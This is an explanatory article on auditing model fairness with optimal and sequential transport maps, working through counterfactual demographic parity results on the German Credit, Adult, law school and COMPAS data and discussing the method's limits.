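In the German Credit data, the protected attribute is sex. The women's average shares are roughly 35% cars, 45% equipment and 20% other. The log-ratio procedure changes them to about 31%, 52% and 18%, close to the actual frequencies among men. This comparison checks the group averages, which would match just as closely if the map had paired the wrong women with the wrong men.

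One woman who borrowed for equipment has the composition 11.38% car, 79.30% equipment and 9.32% other. Matching pairs her with two men who also borrowed for equipment, each with a weight of 0.453, and one who borrowed for something in the "other" class, with a weight of 0.094. The log-ratio procedure gives her counterpart shares of 15.78% car, 69.54% equipment and 14.68% other. Equipment remains the most likely purpose under both procedures, which is somewhat reassuring, though both start from the same classifier.

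Marital status in the Adult data, a set of American census records, is a harder test because its distribution differs so much between men and women. About 62% of the men are married, 27% have never married and 12% are separated, compared with 14%, 44% and 41% of the women. A separated woman's counterpart is therefore more likely to be a married man than a separated one.

Here a more accurate classifier made the transport worse. A simple model that used only occupation, age and weekly hours fitted the data poorly, but after transport the women's average shares were very close to the men's. With a more accurate regression, the averages were 67%, 25% and 8% instead of 62%, 27% and 12%. Charpentier and his coauthors suspect that the assumption of normality is the cause. An accurate classifier gives many people a share close to zero, where small differences in the share become large differences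 in its logarithm. Reducing a share from 1% to 0.1% changes its logarithm by as much as reducing it from 50% to 5%.

The authors warn that a badly calibrated classifier will distort every later step, and that rare categories may have to be merged before the method can be used.

### Categories within the graph

Predicting a category from all the other features also conflicts with moving features in causal order, because some of those features may be effects of the category. If the purpose of a loan influences its size, the size should not help predict the purpose. An appendix to the paper on categories therefore describes a different procedure for graphs. It predicts each category from its parents only, and turns the resulting probabilities into a single category before moving to the next feature.

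Charpentier and his coauthors suggest either drawing that category at random or taking the most probable one. A random draw brings back the problem that compositions were meant to solve. Taking the most probable category always gives the same result, but it can distort the group. If every counterpart had a 62% chance of being married, all of them would become married. The 2026 paper instead transports compositions within the sequential procedure, which avoids random draws. *Functions for Sequential Transport*, a chapter of its e-book, provides code that combines the software from the two earlier papers.

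## Do predictions change under another protected attribute, and how far can the answer be trusted?

An auditor can construct a counterfactual individual for every member of one group and average the resulting changes in prediction. Fernandes Machado and colleagues call this average counterfactual demographic parity (CDP):

CDP = (1/n₀) Σ [m(1, xᵢ*) − m(0, xᵢ)]

The sum runs over the n₀ members of group 0. A CDP of 0.10 means that the model's predicted probability would be ten percentage points higher, on average, if each member were replaced by their counterpart in group 1.

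In their paper on sequential transport, Charpentier and his coauthors computed CDP for logistic regressions on three datasets that fairness researchers often use. For each dataset they trained an aware model, which takes the protected attribute as an input, and an unaware model, which does not. The first column of figures shows the effect of changing the attribute alone.

| Data and model | Attribute alone | Multivariate transport | Fairadapt | Sequential transport |
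|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, aware | 0.22 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.372 |
| Law school, unaware | 0 | 0.182 | 0.192 | 0.182 |
| Adult income, aware | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Adult income, unaware | 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, aware | 0.02 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| COMPAS, unaware | 0 | −0.09 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

### Law school grades

The law school data cover 1,282 Black and 18,285 White students. The models predict whether a student's first-year grade will be above the median from undergraduate grades and LSAT (admission test) scores. In the causal graph, race influences both features, and undergraduate grades influence the LSAT score.

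With the aware model, a Black student's predicted chance of an above-median grade would be about 37 points higher on average if race were changed and grades and test scores were adjusted to match. Changing race alone accounts for 22 of those points, and the counterparts' higher grades and test scores account for the rest. The unaware model's predictions don't change when only race changes, because it doesn't use race, but they would rise by 18 or 19 points once grades and test scores were adjusted, about half the increase under the aware model.

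If the law school had used the aware model to admit only students with more than a 50% predicted chance of earning above-median grades, it would have rejected practically all the Black students, including those who went on to earn such grades. With the features of their sequential counterparts, 68% of those successful Black students would have been admitted, close to the 65% of successful White students.

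The three methods agree to within about 0.01. An appendix to the same paper gives 0.39 and 0.20 for sequential transport on these data, so two calculations with one method differ by more than the three methods differ from each other.

Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems because, as in the births study, the choice of pairing does not affect the average. Any map that moves every feature and exactly reproduces the distribution in group 1 gives a CDP equal to the difference between the two groups' average predictions.

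The height example, with its five women and five men, shows this. The model gave five points per inch, and pairing the women with the men by rank raises their scores by 25 to 30 points each, or 27 on average. Pairing them in reverse order gives the same average, but the individual changes range from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 65. CDP is therefore the same for a sensible pairing as for an absurd one, and amounts to a comparison of groups. The method adds to that comparison by showing the individual changes and the features that produce them.

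### Income and reoffending

The methods give different results on the other two datasets. The Adult models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and CDP measures how the predictions for 662 women would change if they were men. For the aware model, CDP ranges from 0.17 to 0.29 depending on the method. Exact maps would all give the same CDP, so at least two of the methods produced counterparts whose features differ from the men's in ways that affect the average prediction.

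Some of this may be deliberate, since a causal graph can leave a feature such as age unchanged, whereas multivariate transport moves every feature. But the sequential counterparts look wrong in other respects. The aware model wrongly predicts a high income for 10% of men who earn less than $50,000. For women who earn less than $50,000, it predicts a high income for 1% when it uses their own features and for 32% when it uses those of their sequential counterparts.

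The categorical features are a likely source of error, because they make up four of the seven features: country of birth, marital status, type of employer and occupation. This version of sequential transport draws each counterpart's category at random, but chance in the draws cannot explain much of the gap. A prediction lies between 0 and 1, so redrawing the categories would typically shift an average over 662 women by no more than about 0.02. A systematic error in the models that supply the category probabilities could shift the average more, because it would affect all the women in the same direction.

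*Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) points out that multivariate transport maps are generally ill-defined for categorical variables, so multivariate transport is not a reliable benchmark here either.

On the COMPAS data, the models predict which criminal defendants will reoffend within two years. CDP measures how predictions for 4,760 non-White defendants would change if they were White. With the aware model, their predicted risk would fall by an estimated seven points under multivariate transport but rise by an estimated two under sequential transport. An auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on the method.

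The multivariate figure looks more credible as a description of the groups. The aware model labels 45% of White reoffenders and 19% of other White defendants as likely to reoffend. The rates are similar for the multivariate counterparts of non-White defendants (39% and 18%) but much higher for the sequential counterparts (65% and 41%).

Ties may be part of the reason. The theory behind sequential transport assumes that no two people share the same value, but the data include counts of juvenile offences, and many defendants presumably have a count of zero. Suppose 90% of one group and 85% of the other had a count of zero. Everyone in the first group with no juvenile offences would receive a rank of 0.90, which corresponds to at least one offence in the second group, so their counterfactuals would all have a juvenile offence.

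The unaware COMPAS model appears to pass on CDP under sequential transport, with a value of 0.00, but the share of non-reoffenders it labels as likely to reoffend rises from 25% to 38% when they are replaced by their counterparts. Increases in predicted risk for some defendants must be cancelling decreases for others.

### A test with the wrong causal graph

Fernandes Machado and colleagues also tested what happens when the graph is wrong. They simulated 500 people with two features that are independent within each group. Both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group 0, and between 1 and 2 in group 1.

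A person in the middle of group 0, at (0.5, 0.5), has a score of 62.2%. Changing the group alone raises it to 81.8%, and sequential transport with the correct graph raises it to 92.5%. The person's exact counterpart is at (1.5, 1.5), where the score is 92.4%. Multivariate transport, estimated from the same sample, gives 90.4%. Adding a false arrow between the features, in either direction, hardly changed the counterfactual features.

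This result is expected. If two features are independent, a person's rank on one is the same whether or not the comparison is limited to people with similar values of the other. A false arrow between them only makes the estimate noisier, because it leaves fewer people to compare.

Leaving a real arrow out of the graph is more serious, and the test does not cover it. In the earlier simulated example, where the features have a correlation of 0.5 in one group and −0.4 in the other, moving each feature separately gives the person a score of 53.1% instead of 61.6%. It also leaves the moved group with a correlation of 0.5 instead of −0.4. In their 2026 paper, Fernandes Machado and colleagues acknowledge that sequential transport is sensitive to the graph and that mistakes in the graph may distort the results.

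### Many maps between the same two groups

The main objection to the approach is that even perfect estimates of the two groups' distributions cannot show a person's true counterfactual, because infinitely many maps turn one distribution into the other. Optimal transport selects the map that changes people's features least on average, but their features need not actually change that way under another protected attribute.

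De Lara and colleagues showed in 2021 that optimal transport agrees with some causal models. In the linear models they cover, changing the attribute shifts everyone's features by the same amount, so the two groups' distributions differ only in their means. The births data do not fit these models, because weight gain varies more among Black mothers than among other mothers.

Lucas De Lara, the lead author of that paper, later became more critical of optimal transport. In *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025), he and Ganassali worked out when different kinds of transport map agree with a causal model. They found that with an acyclic graph, the optimal transport map gives the causal counterfactual only if it moves each feature independently of the others.

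This follows from how each moved feature responds to a small change in each original feature, which can be written as a square table. If the features are in causal order, an acyclic causal model allows nonzero entries only on the diagonal and on one side of it, because a feature can respond to its causes but not to its effects. The table for an optimal transport map is symmetric, so if the entries on one side are all zero, those on the other side must be too. Each moved feature then depends only on its own original value.

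For normally distributed features, this amounts to requiring the same correlations in both groups. An auditor can check that, although passing the check does not prove that the map is causal. With three or more groups, causal counterfactuals must also be consistent, so that going from group A to group B and then to group C gives the same features as going straight from A to C. Optimal transport maps do not always have this property.

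De Lara and Ganassali reach a more favourable result for the Knothe–Rosenblatt map, on which sequential transport is based. If the groups' distributions are compatible with a causal graph, some causal model with that graph has this map as its counterfactual. Sequential transport therefore gives a possible answer, but the data cannot confirm that it is the true one.

Another response is to report a range of effects instead of picking one map. *Tightening Causal Bounds via Covariate-Aware Optimal Transport* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses transport to find the smallest and largest effects compatible with the data. In the height example, the woman of 64 inches could be paired with any of the five men. Her score would rise under every pairing, by 10 to 50 points, compared with 30 under pairing by rank.

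More information about people can narrow such a range. In one of Lin and colleagues' simulated examples, a treatment raises the outcome by 2 in half the population and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The overall distribution of outcomes is the same with and without the treatment, so the data are compatible with no effect on anyone. Once the analyst knows which half each person belongs to, the smallest possible average squared effect rises from 0 to 4. Their analysis assumes that the treatment is randomly assigned, but race is not.

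### What it would mean to change someone's race

Race raises a problem of its own because it is unclear what intervening on it would involve. One could change the race an employer reads on an application form, or imagine that the applicant had grown up in a different family and neighbourhood. These two changes would lead to different counterfactual individuals.

Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, distinguish two ways of reading such questions. Suppose a signal in a factory has stopped two production lines. If line A had kept running, would line B have kept running too? If someone had overridden the signal on line A, line B would still have stopped. But if line A had kept running because there was no signal, line B would have too. The second reading is a backtracking counterfactual, which leaves the mechanisms alone and changes the background conditions.

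Liu and colleagues use optimal transport to choose among the possible background states. They prove that an optimal solution moves each state compatible with the facts to the nearest state that would have produced the alternative event. Their method requires the causal equations, which auditors seldom have. They call the preference for the smallest change "a modeling choice".

In the graphs that Charpentier and his coauthors use, the protected attribute has no causes. The nearest background state with a different attribute therefore leaves the other background factors unchanged, and the interventional and backtracking readings give the same counterfactual individual. The two would differ if the graph included causes of race, such as ancestry. A backtracking answer would then change the person's ancestry and anything else that ancestry influences, such as inherited wealth.

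Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2026) make no causal claim about race without further assumptions. They treat the results as describing how two groups differ, with the difference divided according to the graph. An auditor can report that a model gives different scores to people of equal rank in the two groups, but not that race caused the difference.

### Which differences count as unfair

Even a true counterfactual would not settle whether a difference is discriminatory. The sequential transport paper draws on the idea of a resolving variable from Kilbertus and colleagues (2017). According to the paper, if Black mothers had less surgery because their babies tended to be smaller, that would not in itself be discrimination.

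This is hard to reconcile with their own measure, because a mutatis mutandis comparison changes the baby's weight and so includes the difference they consider legitimate. Someone who regards birth weight as a resolving variable should use the figures from the births study that hold weight fixed.

Splitting the total makes the choice visible. For a model under audit, the two parts are

- mediated: m(0, x*) − m(0, x)
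- direct: m(1, x*) − m(0, x*)

The mediated part is the change in the score when the features change and the group stays the same, and the direct part is the further change when the group then changes too. The size of each part depends on this order. For the simulated person whose score rose by about 43 points, changing the features first gives a mediated part of +63 and a direct part of −20. Changing the group first, as the sequential transport paper does, gives about +54 and −11.

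The 2026 paper applies the split to COMPAS, using actual reoffending instead of a model's predictions. It fits a separate random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) for each group. The figures are estimated changes in the probability of reoffending if non-White defendants had been White.

| Method | Mediated | Direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential transport | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
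| Multivariate transport | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Smoothed multivariate transport | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Fairadapt | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Linear mediation analysis | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Neural networks (normalizing flows) | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |

In the new analysis, sequential transport gives a total of −0.08, whereas the earlier paper reported a CDP of 0.02 for the aware model. The two figures should be similar, because a logistic regression that includes race reproduces each group's average outcome in the data used to fit it. With exact maps, both figures would therefore be close to the raw difference in reoffending rates. The new analysis differs from the earlier one in several ways, including a simpler graph and the use of compositions for categories, and the results do not show which change caused the gap.

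By the paper's estimate, the mediators account for about two-thirds of the total. When the features are moved one at a time, the number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge contribute most. Whether those contributions are fair depends on how the records came about. A long record might reflect a person's conduct or heavier policing of their neighbourhood.

Age contributes modestly but, like the mother's age in the smoking example, it arguably should not be moved at all. The graph has an arrow from race to age, but the groups differ in age partly because of who was arrested and so entered the data. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* raises a related concern that making age independent of a protected attribute would require altering customers' ages.

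Fernandes Machado and colleagues left for future work the problem of correcting a model once an auditor has decided which differences are unfair. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), by other researchers, describes a way to adjust a model's predictions after training. The method first uses each person's features and group to recover a background variable V. Under the paper's assumptions, a model is counterfactually fair if, among people with the same V, its predictions have the same distribution in every group. The method can therefore apply existing techniques for demographic parity at each value of V.

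That method defines the counterfactual individual differently. It keeps V but redraws the remaining chance influences, such as a noisy neighbour who disturbed a student's homework. Sequential transport would instead carry the neighbour's effect over to the counterpart, because that effect is part of the student's rank.
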